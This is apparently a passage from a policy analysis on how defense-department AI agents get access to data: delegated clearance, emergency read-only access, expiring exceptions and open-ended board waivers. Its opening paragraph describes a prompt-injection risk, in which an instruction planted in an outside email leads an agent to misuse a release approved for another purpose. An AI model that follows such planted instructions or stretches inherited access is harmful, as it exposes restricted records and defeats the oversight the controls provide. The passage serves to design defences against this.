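The argument against letting her agent inherit her claim automatically is that her clearance and purpose are facts about her. The department investigated her background, and she can explain why she needs the reports. Her agent has not been investigated, and it may also work on other tasks or read email from outside the department. If it inherited her claim, an instruction planted in one of those emails could cause it to use a release that the CDAO approved for a different purpose.

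Under the overlap rule for delegation, the CDAO's order can reasonably be read as adding the readiness reports to the officer's rights, but not to the agent's own rights or the scope of its task. The order therefore allows the command to approve the agent's access but doesn't grant that access automatically. The access instruction supports this reading because it requires an NPE that acts as a user to have its own identity and authorization.

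The command would still have to decide what to approve. It could let the agent read 20 reports for one analysis and block outgoing messages during that session. The officer would get her analysis, and the agent wouldn't keep access to every later report. But if the command takes a week to decide, the officer will probably paste the reports in herself, and the component won't have the more detailed record that a separate approval would have created.

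### Speed against permanent exceptions

Commanders who favor wider access argue that delays cause deaths. Suppose an agent is looking for blood supplies for a field hospital and the nearest stock belongs to another service. If the decision point denies it access to that service's records, and the person who could approve the request is asleep, a patient may die even though the access controls worked as designed. Letting the agent read a blood inventory it didn't need would do little harm by comparison.

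The AI strategy similarly tells the department to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In DLT's *DISA Boosts ICAM to Enhance Zero Trust* (2025), a DISA official discussing links between the military branches' identity systems raised a narrower concern, that someone with authorization could lose access because they couldn't "reach back" to the service that would grant it. With McDougall's account, this is credible evidence that controls can interfere with military work. None of these sources connects a particular death to a refused request, so they don't establish how much risk faster access would justify.

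Security officials worry that temporary exceptions become permanent. According to MeriTalk, the department deployed authentication technology during the pandemic so that its staff could use Microsoft Teams remotely. The same DISA official said the decision met an immediate need but may not suit the department in the future, and DISA was still working out what should replace it. This example concerns a whole system rather than one user's emergency access, but it shows how a quick fix can stay in use after the emergency ends.

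Exceptions can also outlast a change of policy. When the Department of Defense revised its rules on multi-factor authentication, a department memorandum left existing exceptions for certain methods in force until they expired. This avoids sudden lockouts.

The DoW CIO guide tries to stop manual processes from becoming "unmanaged permanent alternatives". Each exception needs an owner, a justification, substitute controls, a way to revoke access, a plan to move to the normal system and "an expiration or review date". An agent's access ends on an expiration date unless someone renews it, but with only a review date, it continues if the reviewer is busy or has changed jobs.

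The two sides' concerns are easier to reconcile for agents than for people. Software can grant the agent looking for blood supplies read-only access within a second, end it after an hour and send the record to a reviewer in the morning. The commander doesn't have to wait, and no one has to remember to end the exception. This works for actions that do little harm or are reversible. Someone with authority should approve an agent's request to redirect ammunition or change firewall rules before it acts, even in an emergency, because a later review may come too late.

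The AI strategy's Barrier Removal Board could weaken such limits. It meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement, presumably including the department's own access instructions. The strategy sets no time limit on the board's waivers. If the board exempted an agent from an access rule without an end date, the exemption could still apply after an engineer replaced the agent's model and its original sponsor moved to another post.
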